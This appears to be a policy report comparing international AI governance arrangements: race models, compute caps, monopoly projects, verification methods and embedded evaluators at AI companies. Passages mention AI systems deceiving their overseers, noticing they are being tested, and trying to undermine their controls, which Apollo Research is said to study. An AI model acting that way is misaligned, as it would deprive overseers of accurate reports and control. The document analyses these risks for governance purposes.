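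What a country could do after leaving matters as much as the gap between the tiers. Bilge's joint laboratory could train on 250 times as much computing as national developers. But if Canada left his treaty, the company with 300,000 chips could match the laboratory's largest permitted run in under three days. A low line would need strict limits on chips as well. With a line at 10^27 FLOP, the same company would need about three months to reach it, and almost three years to complete a training run ten times larger.

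### Why should the joint laboratory be exempt?

If nobody knows how to control AI above the cap, an international laboratory could lose control of it just as a company could. If the laboratory does know how, it could teach the companies, and there would be less reason to forbid them to build it. This is a problem for any tiered regime, especially MAGIC, whose supporters want a moratorium on the grounds that existing methods are unsafe. The arrangement is also a political problem, because a government may accept a universal ban but find it much harder to accept one that exempts a laboratory led by its rival.

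Supporters of an exemption can reply that some things can be kept safely in only a few places. Governments let just two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, keep the smallpox virus. A well-guarded AI laboratory would likewise make it harder for criminals or hostile states to steal a dangerous model. Fewer developers also means fewer chances of an accident. If each of five developers had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single developer.

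This answers the worries about theft and numbers, but not the worry about control. Virologists understand how smallpox spreads and have a vaccine, whereas AI researchers may have nothing comparable for a system much smarter than they are. Guards who keep thieves out may not stop an AI from deceiving the people who work with it. Even a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year would add up to about 40 per cent over ten years.

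The other replies are that a laboratory with no rival could be careful without falling behind, and that it could stop when it found a problem. These arguments are strong if most of the danger comes from haste. However, the laboratory would still have rivals if China stayed out or if the gap between it and the national developers was small. Its members might also want a return on a $1 trillion investment.

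The freedom to stop also would not help much if the laboratory did not know when to stop. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute, which wrote in 2024 that tests could not certify a system as safe. A model might pass every test and still be dangerous in a situation that nobody had thought to test.

The joint laboratory's exemption from the cap is easiest to defend when it comes with a condition. MAGIC would have to prove a model safe before making a more capable one, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues would forbid everyone from taking "unacceptable" risks until adequate controls existed. MIRI would exempt certain kinds of work, such as specialised medical training runs, rather than a particular developer. Intelsat for AGI requires extensive testing but not proof of safety, so its supporters have to argue that a careful laboratory that is able to pause is safe enough.

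If the joint laboratory found a reliable way to control its models, the case for forbidding others to use the same method would become much weaker. Governments might still want to keep some models from terrorists, but licences could partly achieve that. Yet the laboratory would have a financial reason to keep the cap on other developers where it was. One reader of *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD could raise money by selling shares and subscriptions to its models. In *Taking control*, MAGIC sets and updates the cap itself. A laboratory that both sold its models and set the cap would be deciding how much its own competitors were allowed to build.

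## Is a single developer the only stable way out of racing?

A joint laboratory that sold models and also set its competitors' cap would be an awkward institution, but it might be worth having if nothing else could end the race. The argument that nothing else could runs as follows:

1. The first developer to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. So if there are several developers, each gains by moving faster.
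3. No cap, licence or threat removes that gain.
4. A monopoly does remove it.
5. So only a monopoly ends the race.

An arrangement is stable if no party can do better by departing from it while the others keep to it. A race can also be stable in this sense, which is why it is hard to leave.

Supporters of a joint project rely on parts of this argument, though MacAskill, for example, bases his case mainly on the freedom to pause. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, states the first premise in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where he writes that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". He concluded that the United States and its allies had to win the race and thought a treaty to stop the race was fanciful.

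### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race with four variables:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 1 (total safety) to 0 (no precautions).
- **e** is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

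Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, while a disaster is worth 0 to all.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses total safety, it scores −0.2. The rival can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8, which gives it almost an 80 per cent chance of a safe win. The leader then cuts its safety to get back in front, and so on. They stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.2, because the rival would have to cut its own safety below zero to overtake it. The leader wins, with an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

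In general, a leader in this position chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5, the leader above could choose 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall to 60 per cent. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses µ/(en), again up to 1. The table shows the average chance of disaster when µ is 1, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

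| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 1.3 per cent with five teams and 3 per cent with two. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

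A more surprising result is that the race is safest when the teams know nothing about their own position or their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. Any agreement that relies on openness could therefore make the race more dangerous if its inspectors reveal how close the race is.

In the model, a single team has nobody to beat, so it chooses total safety and the chance of disaster is zero. This result is weaker support for a monopoly than it appears, because the model assumes that any team willing to go slowly can make its AI perfectly safe. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, a monopolist could take every precaution and still fail.

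Even in the model, a monopoly is only one way to remove the danger. When neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's, halving the enmity between them also reduces the danger to zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by merging teams, building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

### The same race with a ceiling

The model has no cap, but one is easy to add. The following illustration is not a result from the paper. Suppose enmity is 1 and inspectors allow neither of the two teams above to score more than a set ceiling. If both teams reach the ceiling, each has an even chance of finishing first.

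| Ceiling | Leader's safety | Rival's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 30% |
| −0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 5% |
| −0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The last ceiling is the score the weaker team gets with total safety. Neither team can gain by cutting corners, because the rules forbid using the extra speed. The leader's advantage is worthless while the ceiling holds, but the leader is still better off because its chance of a safe win rises from 20 to 50 per cent. With a higher ceiling, both teams cut safety until they reach it, much as developers would race up to a generous limit on training compute.

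The ceiling has to be enforced, because a team that secretly exceeds the last ceiling by a little wins almost for certain and with almost total safety. Suppose there are two teams, and the only penalty for getting caught is that the cheat drops out and the other team wins. Cheating then improves a team's chance of winning if the probability of getting caught is below 50 per cent. With n teams at the ceiling, that threshold rises to (n − 1)/n. It is 80 per cent for five teams, because an honest team among five has only a 20 per cent chance of winning and so has more to gain by cheating. Heavier penalties would lower these thresholds. The rising threshold is a reason to prefer two developers to five, but it doesn't show that there must be only one.

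### How decisive is being first?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think AI is transformative but expect people and organisations to set the pace at which it changes society. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available. If they are right, the first developer of a much better model gets a valuable product, but others have time to catch up before it has changed society much.

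They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research by itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents produced. AI has made much faster progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check. They plan to repeat the tests with better models, and this part of their case could go out of date quickly.

Their point about slow institutions is more convincing for the economy than for war. A new drug needs trials and a regulator's approval, while a new cyberweapon needs neither. But *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Military capability must increase suddenly, because if it grows gradually other countries can keep up or intervene. The new AI must also be able to defeat nuclear deterrence. James Fearon doubted that AGI could do this, and Delaney has similar doubts about an early superintelligence.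 If it used tiny drones to block missile launchers, for example, dozens of warheads might still survive.

Some analysts think spies could also shorten the advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss this view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to act in a crisis. Planes and missiles are easy to count, whereas two governments can look at the same AI programmes and disagree about who is ahead.

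So governments could race because they believe the first premise, even if it is false. In that case, better evidence about what a lead is worth would reduce their incentive to race without any new institution.

### When does moving faster pay?

A developer gains by moving faster only if the better chance of winning is worth more than the added danger. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, turn this into an exact condition. Two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives A and the second receives B. If only one accelerates, the careful country still comes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost, c, for the added risk of catastrophe. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does if

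(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 10, both countries accelerate, and each can expect 50 instead of the 60 it would expect if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 20, neither country gains by accelerating while the other is careful, so it is stable for both to be careful. But it is also stable for both to accelerate, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better to join in. Game theorists call this a coordination game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Here both countries can be careful without giving up something they want, as long as each is confident that the other will be careful too.

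The second premise is therefore true in the first case and false in the second. Even in the first case, countries may hold back if they choose repeatedly. Suppose c = 10 and there is a 10 per cent chance in each round that someone reaches AGI. Until then, ordinary AI earns the same whatever the countries do, and each country will accelerate for good if the other does. Accelerating first is worth only 10 per cent of 16, or 1.6, in the first round. It also makes the full cost of 10 certain, because from then on AGI will come from accelerated development, so both countries do better to be careful.

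If the chance of AGI in the next round rises to 90 per cent, breaking the agreement is worth 14.4, which is more than 10, so restraint no longer holds. With these numbers, that happens once the chance passes 62.5 per cent. An agreement that worked well for years could therefore fail just before AGI, when it mattered most. Abraham and colleagues add that a threat to retaliate works only if each country can detect what the other is doing.

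Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one country to be ahead and losing control to be far worse than losing the race. A safe win is worth 1, and W is how much of that value the loser misses. They put the chance of losing control in a race at 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers. The numbers below, calculated from their formulas, show how bad losing control must be, compared with how good a safe win is, before a country prefers to pause.

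| Situation | Pauses if the other country pauses | Pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, winner takes all (W = 1) | 1.6 times | 8.9 times |
| Equal countries, smaller prize (W = 0.7) | 0.8 times | 5.9 times |
| Equal countries, W = 1, more uncertainty about reaching superintelligence | 0.8 times | 2.2 times |
| A country with a 27% chance of winning an equal race, W = 1 | 2.8 times | 13.4 times |

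The figures in the first column are quite low. A government that thought human extinction possible would surely consider it more than twice as bad as a safe win was good. The last row is less encouraging, because the country that is behind has the most to gain from a gamble. If the United States is ahead, China may be the harder of the two to persuade. The model's assumptions are also more favorable to pauses than they appear, since a "pause" means slow, safe development that one country still wins, and neither country has to give up superintelligence.

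*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, compares racing with building nothing. A mutual halt is stable if the chance that the winner loses control is greater than W/(W + D), where W is now the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, any chance above 10 per cent is enough. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. One reader objected that leaders might value winning much more than the post assumes, because superintelligence could mean living approximately forever instead of dying of old age.

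In all of these models, fear of disaster can make restraint stable without a monopoly. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that accumulated risks could create conditions for cooperation. But the models represent each country as a single rational player. A president who faces an election, or a company that needs to raise money, may care more about the next few months than about any of the payoffs in the models.

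### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the first premise for the sake of argument and use it against racing. If superintelligence would put every other country at the winner's mercy, then other countries have good reason to attack a project before it is finished. A country could avoid this in three ways, and none of them works well:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would do. But then they would not be racing, and there would be no need to beat them.
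- It might keep the project secret. But the data centres would be too large to hide.
- Its rivals might hold off because they expected to win. But then the race would be close, and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

Spying creates a similar problem. If spies can get into the project, its rivals can keep up by stealing the results. If they can't, the rivals have more reason to attack.

The first premise also makes loss of control more likely. To overpower every other army and every other advanced AI, a system would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving its makers very little time to work out how to control it. Whoever did control such a system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones.

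Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11 per cent chance that the other will. They therefore say that verification could be far from perfect. But this threshold depends heavily on the value of mutual restraint. If it were worth only 3, each country would need to be at least 50 per cent confident that the other would hold back.

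They also show how a government might decide to build anyway. If it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence but a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build one if it holds back, and it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of the rival building one to below 10 per cent would change its decision, even if the agreement was not completely reliable.

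The trap applies to some monopolies as well as to national projects. If China joined a sole international developer as a real partner, it would have much less reason to attack. If the project consisted of the United States and eight friendly countries, as MacAskill's would at first, China could see it as a bid for dominance, like a national project. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A project that set out to get decisively ahead might change that.

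### Can a cap remove the gain?

Licences alone leave developers with a reason to be first, and threats of sabotage may fail or come too late. The third premise therefore depends mostly on caps. The philosophy teacher quotes Aschenbrenner's objection that "breakout" would be too easy. If a few months' lead can be decisive, each side will fear that the other is about to break the agreement, and will want to break it first.

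This objection is serious if the cap is high, because developers just below it would still have their best researchers, huge numbers of chips and models close to the forbidden level. It is much weaker if the cap is low. If developers are years away from superintelligence and inspectors can find a forbidden project within months, the others have plenty of time to respond when one developer breaks the agreement.

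A monopoly faces the same difficulty, because a rule that only one organisation may build frontier AI is a cap on everyone else. Inspectors who cannot find a secret training run by a company that is allowed to train smaller models will have about as much trouble finding one by a company that must leave frontier work to the joint project. So if the third premise is true because nobody can enforce limits, a legal monopoly fails too.

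A monopoly does have two advantages. Inspectors would have fewer judgements to make, an argument the planners of 1946 also made about uranium. The monopoly project could also stay well ahead, so a country that broke out would have further to go and would face a stronger opponent. Both advantages come from keeping other developers far from the frontier. A low cap on everyone would provide much of the first advantage and keep breakout slow, but no one would be ahead and able to respond with better AI.

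### Would a monopoly remove it?

Organisations that merge stop competing with each other, but their members may continue to compete in other ways. Governments in a joint project could compete over who appointed its managers, whose engineers could access the weights and where the next data centre was built. Each government could also keep a team at home, ready to use whatever its staff had learned on the project. If the project hired two companies, each would want to impress the governments before they awarded the next contract.

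By the definition of stability above, a monopoly is stable only if no member gains by taking control of the project or leaving with its knowledge. The prize is larger than in an ordinary race, because the project has the most advanced AI in the world and no comparable rival to restrain it. Good voting rules and divided data centres would make either move harder, but a government that thought another member was about to try one would still have a reason to act first.

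Countries outside the project would respond too. If a joint project announced training runs ten times larger than anyone else's, a rival government would have a strong reason to pool its own companies. Two competing blocs would then replace several competing companies. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this helps if enmity stays the same, because there are fewer teams. If nobody knows anyone's capability and µ is 1, going from five teams to two at an enmity of 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 60 per cent to zero. But if the merger also raises enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster falls only to 50 per cent.

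### One Western project or several

In a 2024 note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson asked a smaller version of the question, whether the West, by which they mostly meant the United States, should have one AGI project or several. One project would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, since teams inside it could still race one another and regulation could restrain companies that stayed separate. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies examine one another's systems and want to look more responsible than their rivals.

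They found the effect on the race with China unclear. Pooling America's chips could speed up its research and widen its lead, which would give it more time to pause later. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by pooling its own resources, stealing more or blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment.

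Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed a single project, mainly because of the danger of concentrated power, and listed several ways they could be wrong. For instance, regulators might fail to stop Western companies from racing, or only a single project might be able to protect its model weights from theft. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many of their readers did.

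Some readers thought this last figure was decisive. Power can concentrate in human hands only if humans stay in control, so someone who expects AI to take over has less reason to worry about who owns it. Another objection was that each project carries a separate risk, even if nobody is racing, and that an aligned system built three months earlier may not be able to stop one that escapes control. One reader made a similar point about theft. Suppose hackers have a 50 per cent chance of robbing one large project and a 33 per cent chance of robbing each of three smaller ones. Their chance of robbing at least one of the three is then 70 per cent.

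The argument about separate gambles is strong if failures are independent and one failure would ruin everything. It is weaker if all the projects use the same methods, because they would tend to succeed or fail together. Defenders of having several projects also replied that one success could rescue the others. A careful company might find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or produce such clear evidence of danger that everyone stopped. Critics answered that companies rarely share valuable secrets with competitors.

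Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "centralised". One critic argued that development is already centralised if a regulator decides who may train which models, and by what methods. Hadshar and Davidson count it as centralised only if a single project does all the pretraining. Under a strict shared cap, one body sets the rules for several developers. This can prevent many of the gambles that worried the critic, while leaving more than one organisation able to build and inspect advanced AI.

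They also deny that market forces or a decisive lead must eventually leave only one project. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and each still make a profit. Governments could make the leader sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. They could also require it to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Selling the weights would limit its lead but also give more people access to powerful models, which is dangerous if those models can help someone build weapons.

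### When the argument works

For a monopoly to be the only stable way out, governments must believe that a short lead in superintelligence is decisive and that the danger of losing control is too small to make them hold back. This is awkward for people who support a monopoly on safety grounds, because governments that don't fear losing control have less reason to give up their own developers and join a joint project. If they did fear it, they would have a reason to accept mutual limits.

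The project must also include every country that could build a serious rival, or be so far ahead that countries outside it cannot catch up. Its members must be unable to take the technology home. Otherwise the race continues, either with outside countries or among the members.

Finally, a monopoly is the only stable option only if inspectors are fast enough to protect a monopoly but too slow to protect a cap. Suppose they need three months to find a secret project. If a cap leaves several developers two months from superintelligence, one of them could build it before inspectors found the project. If a monopoly keeps everyone else a year away, inspectors would have nine months to spare. But governments could get the same nine months by lowering the cap until every developer was a year away. They would need a monopoly only if they also wanted someone to work closer to superintelligence than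 that, for example because safety researchers could learn what they needed only from more advanced systems.

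## What inspectors would have to verify under each arrangement

How quickly inspectors could find a secret project depends largely on how many chips it would need. A government would struggle to hide 300,000 chips, but it could fit 300 in a large room.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to account for what known AI data centres are doing, and they have to establish that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips spread over many small sites, that could be used to break the rules. Both tasks differ from one arrangement to another.

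| Arrangement | What they must show at known sites | What they must show everywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Sole international developer | The project obeys its owners | Nobody else trains frontier AI |
| Shared cap | Every developer stays under the limit | Nobody exceeds the limit in secret |
| Licensing regime | Companies really follow their safety practices | Nobody trains without a required licence |
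| Mutual deterrence | Whatever intelligence services can learn | Whatever intelligence services can learn |
| Tiered regime | The joint laboratory obeys its owners, and national developers stay under the limit | Nobody exceeds the limit in secret |

A cap on the size of training runs requires inspectors to know the least about what goes on inside a company, because they can measure a run's size without understanding the model. To enforce a limit on the share of computing that goes into capabilities research, they must know what each job is for. A waiting period requires them to know whether researchers are already using the new model in their own work.

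LicLicensing requires deeper access still, because the regulator has to judge how a company behaves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the finished model is not enough. Apollo, which tests whether AI models work against their developers, points out that the Hugging Face incident arose long before there was a final version to test. A model can do serious harm inside the company before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms. A model may also notice that it is being tested.

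The owners of a sole developer would have the even harder task of verifying that managers, engineers and the AI itself were following the agreed rules, and the methods for finding a secret loyalty in a model are still weak. Under a cap, countries don't share a model, so nobody has to prove this to a foreign government. A tiered regime needs the checks required for both a sole developer and a cap. Under Forethought's version, supervisors would also have to make sure that any approved run above the 10^27 threshold did not produce a model that could automate AI research.

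### How many chips a forbidden run needs

This report assumes that one H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. Dividing the total operations in a training run by the 90-day figure gives the number of chips a cheat would need to finish the run in that time. The costs below use MIRI's 2025 price for the chips.

| Size of run | H100s to finish in 90 days | H100s to finish in a year | Cost of the 90-day cluster | American homes using as much power |
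|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 79,000 | $10 billion | 270,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 7,900 | $1 billion | 27,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 790 | $100 million | 2,700 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 79 | $10 million | 270 |

The first cluster would be one of the largest industrial projects in most countries. A medium-sized company could afford the last cluster, whose electricity use would not stand out in a city. A cheat willing to wait a year would need only a quarter as many chips.

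A lower threshold also requires a more accurate count of the world's chips. By Epoch AI's middle estimates, the five developers listed at the start of this report had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025. That is enough for 19 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^27 FLOP each, or about 19,000 of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors enforcing the higher limit could lose track of almost 5 per cent of the chips, and even if all the missing chips ended up in one place, they would be too few to break the limit within 90 days. Inspectors enforcing the lower limit could lose track of only about one chip in 19,000.

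MIRI's limit of sixteen unmonitored chips is meant to prevent large hidden training runs, since sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But twenty groups of sixteen, each legal by itself, have 320 chips between them and could reach that total in 90 days if their owners could link them efficiently. Slow connections would make this harder, but inspectors would still have to show that small groups were not working together, which is much more intrusive than counting chips in large buildings.

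If thresholds are badly chosen, a cluster below the threshold for speed can still carry out a training run above the threshold for total computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives two figures of the kind that regulatory proposals use: 10^20 operations a second for a cluster, and 10^25 operations in total for a training run. A cluster that sustained 10^19 operations a second would stay below the first threshold and cross the second in under 12 days.

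### Is a monopoly easier to verify?

A monopoly would leave inspectors only one legal site to watch, which is the usual argument for it. This makes evidence easier to judge, as the planners of 1946 saw, but inspectors would still have to search almost as widely for illegal sites.

Suppose a treaty lets one project train above 10^26 FLOP and forbids everyone else from doing so. Inspectors would have to rule out hidden clusters of about 32,000 chips. If the treaty instead let five developers train up to 10^26 FLOP and let nobody go further, inspectors would have to rule out hidden clusters of the same size. In both cases, they would have to show that no such cluster exists in any country that could have built one.

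Under an international monopoly, companies would still keep large data centres to serve customers, and they could use the same chips for training. Inspectors would therefore have to check these data centres under either arrangement.

The height of the compute threshold affects inspectors' work much more than the number of developers does. Going from one developer to five might mean five times as many records to read and people to interview at the permitted sites, but lowering the threshold from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP makes a thousand times as many groups of chips able to break the rule.

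A better argument for a monopoly is that a joint project with a long lead might tolerate fairly large training runs by others, while companies under a cap that high would still race up to it. The monopoly could therefore set a higher threshold, which would make the search easier. This works only if models below the threshold are safe to leave alone. If the monopoly had to forbid everyone else from training models like most of the Claude releases of 2026, which stayed below 10^26 FLOP, it would need nearly as thorough a search as a strict cap would.

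### From counting chips to checking what they do

A chip register would record who made, bought and holds each advanced chip. New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. To track those already in use, Scher and colleagues would combine company reports, sales records, electricity monitoring, intelligence, tip-offs and inspections at short notice. None of this requires new technology, but it does require laws and a lot of cooperation. Even a very good register would show only where the chips are, so inspectors would still have to find out what they are being used for.

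Al Ramiah and colleagues propose building on a register to create a "Compute Pause Button", which would let governments stop large training runs by restricting access to computing power. They compare it to income tax. A law sets the rate, employers withhold the tax before paying wages, and auditors check the accounts afterwards. For AI, a treaty would set the limit, sellers would check their customers, and chips would block forbidden runs. Inspectors would then look for any violations that got past these controls.

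The paper describes several ways of building limits into the hardware. A chip could have a maximum number of operations, work only while it had a valid licence, or communicate only with a fixed group of other chips. The last limit would be especially useful for a low threshold, because 320 chips that can't work together can't easily train one large model. But Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. Manufacturers could add them to future chips, but the millions already in data centres would be much harder to change. They also do not assume that governments are willing or prepared to set up such a system.

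Inspectors could visit data centres sooner. They already know how to count equipment and read a power meter, so the main obstacle is permission. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that many verification methods require substantial access to data centres, which could expose unrelated secrets. It recommends building AI data centres separately from ordinary ones and well away from sensitive military sites. That is sensible advice for new data centres, but it would not help much with existing ones that mix AI with other computing.

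The hardest layer to build is a check on what the chips are computing. Inspectors would first have to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or running an old one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes two approaches. In the first, security features inside AI chips could reliably record the chips' work for confidential analysis. In the second, inspectors could bring their own equipment. The operator would declare what its chips had done, and separate, physically protected computers would repeat samples of the work to see whether the results matched. Sensors, such as power meters, would estimate how much computing the building had done in total. If the declared jobs added up to less than that total, the operator would have to explain the difference.

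The register's arithmetic also applies to these checks. Suppose a company has a million H100s and auditors can account for their use to within 6 per cent, the error Larsen and Dean hope to achieve. The 60,000 chips unaccounted for could perform 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, which is less than a fifth of a 10^27 limit but 190 times a 10^24 limit. Accounting that is good enough for a high limit could therefore be almost useless for a low one, unless the hardware also prevented training. The paper recommends several overlapping layers of checks, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat more than one.

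### Interviews and whistleblowers

People working on a secret project know things about it that instruments cannot measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that interviews and whistleblowers will be critical if governments need a verification system soon, because inspectors have used both before and neither requires new technology. Both are also among the few ways to enforce a ban on research into better algorithms, which a small team could pursue with very few chips. MIRI's agreement relies on them for this.

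This layer is ready only if people can speak safely. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the dismissals show why companies should not be left to oversee themselves. Whoever is right, an employee who had read about the dispute might hesitate to talk to an inspector.

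A treaty would have to protect whistleblowers in every member country. That may be harder in China, where an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a military laboratory could be charged with spying. An American engineer who did the same would also risk prison, so both countries would have to change their laws.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside experts began working inside American AI companies in the second half of 2026, which gives some idea of how inspection might work. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

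Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most open. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and internal tools, according to Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can remove information in set categories, such as customers' data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

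These are much better terms than METR had before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes an assessment that METR agreed to earlier, in which the reviewers saw only Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether, though it removed nothing.

Giving METR more access left Anthropic with more information to remove. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR's staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks from August to October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on benchmarks, staff numbers, AI use and training compute. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure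 were near 1.3 or 3 times.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove anything not already public, which is a broader right than the one it described in October. Anthropic said it was trying to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

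OpenAI named four groups of assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Each has a narrower job.

| Assessor | What it will study | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their controls, and whether anyone would notice | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | The first phase covers only that run |
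| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may remove confidential information from their reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said, Apollo can make the refusal public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project with staff whom OpenAI must approve. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will give its full findings, including those the public will not see, to a safety committee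 of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the management.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees that it does not meet the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to invite them voluntarily (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

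OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier tried to keep more control over what auditors could publish, according to Radar Digital's account of Reuters' reporting, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Would their reports convince Beijing?

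Suppose the United States and China had agreed to limit AI progress to 1.5 times its earlier rate, and China asked whether Anthropic was complying. METR's best estimate would suggest it was not, but METR would not be surprised by a rate of 1.3, which would be within the limit. After eleven weeks inside the company, METR's evaluators could not have determined whether it was complying, and Chinese officials could not have examined most of the best evidence themselves.

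The redactions would be a lasting problem. Anthropic withholds evidence that could help competitors, and it would most want to keep that evidence from a foreign government with its own AI companies. The same government would have the least reason to accept the word of METR, an American non-profit. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for a government with legal powers over the bank, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

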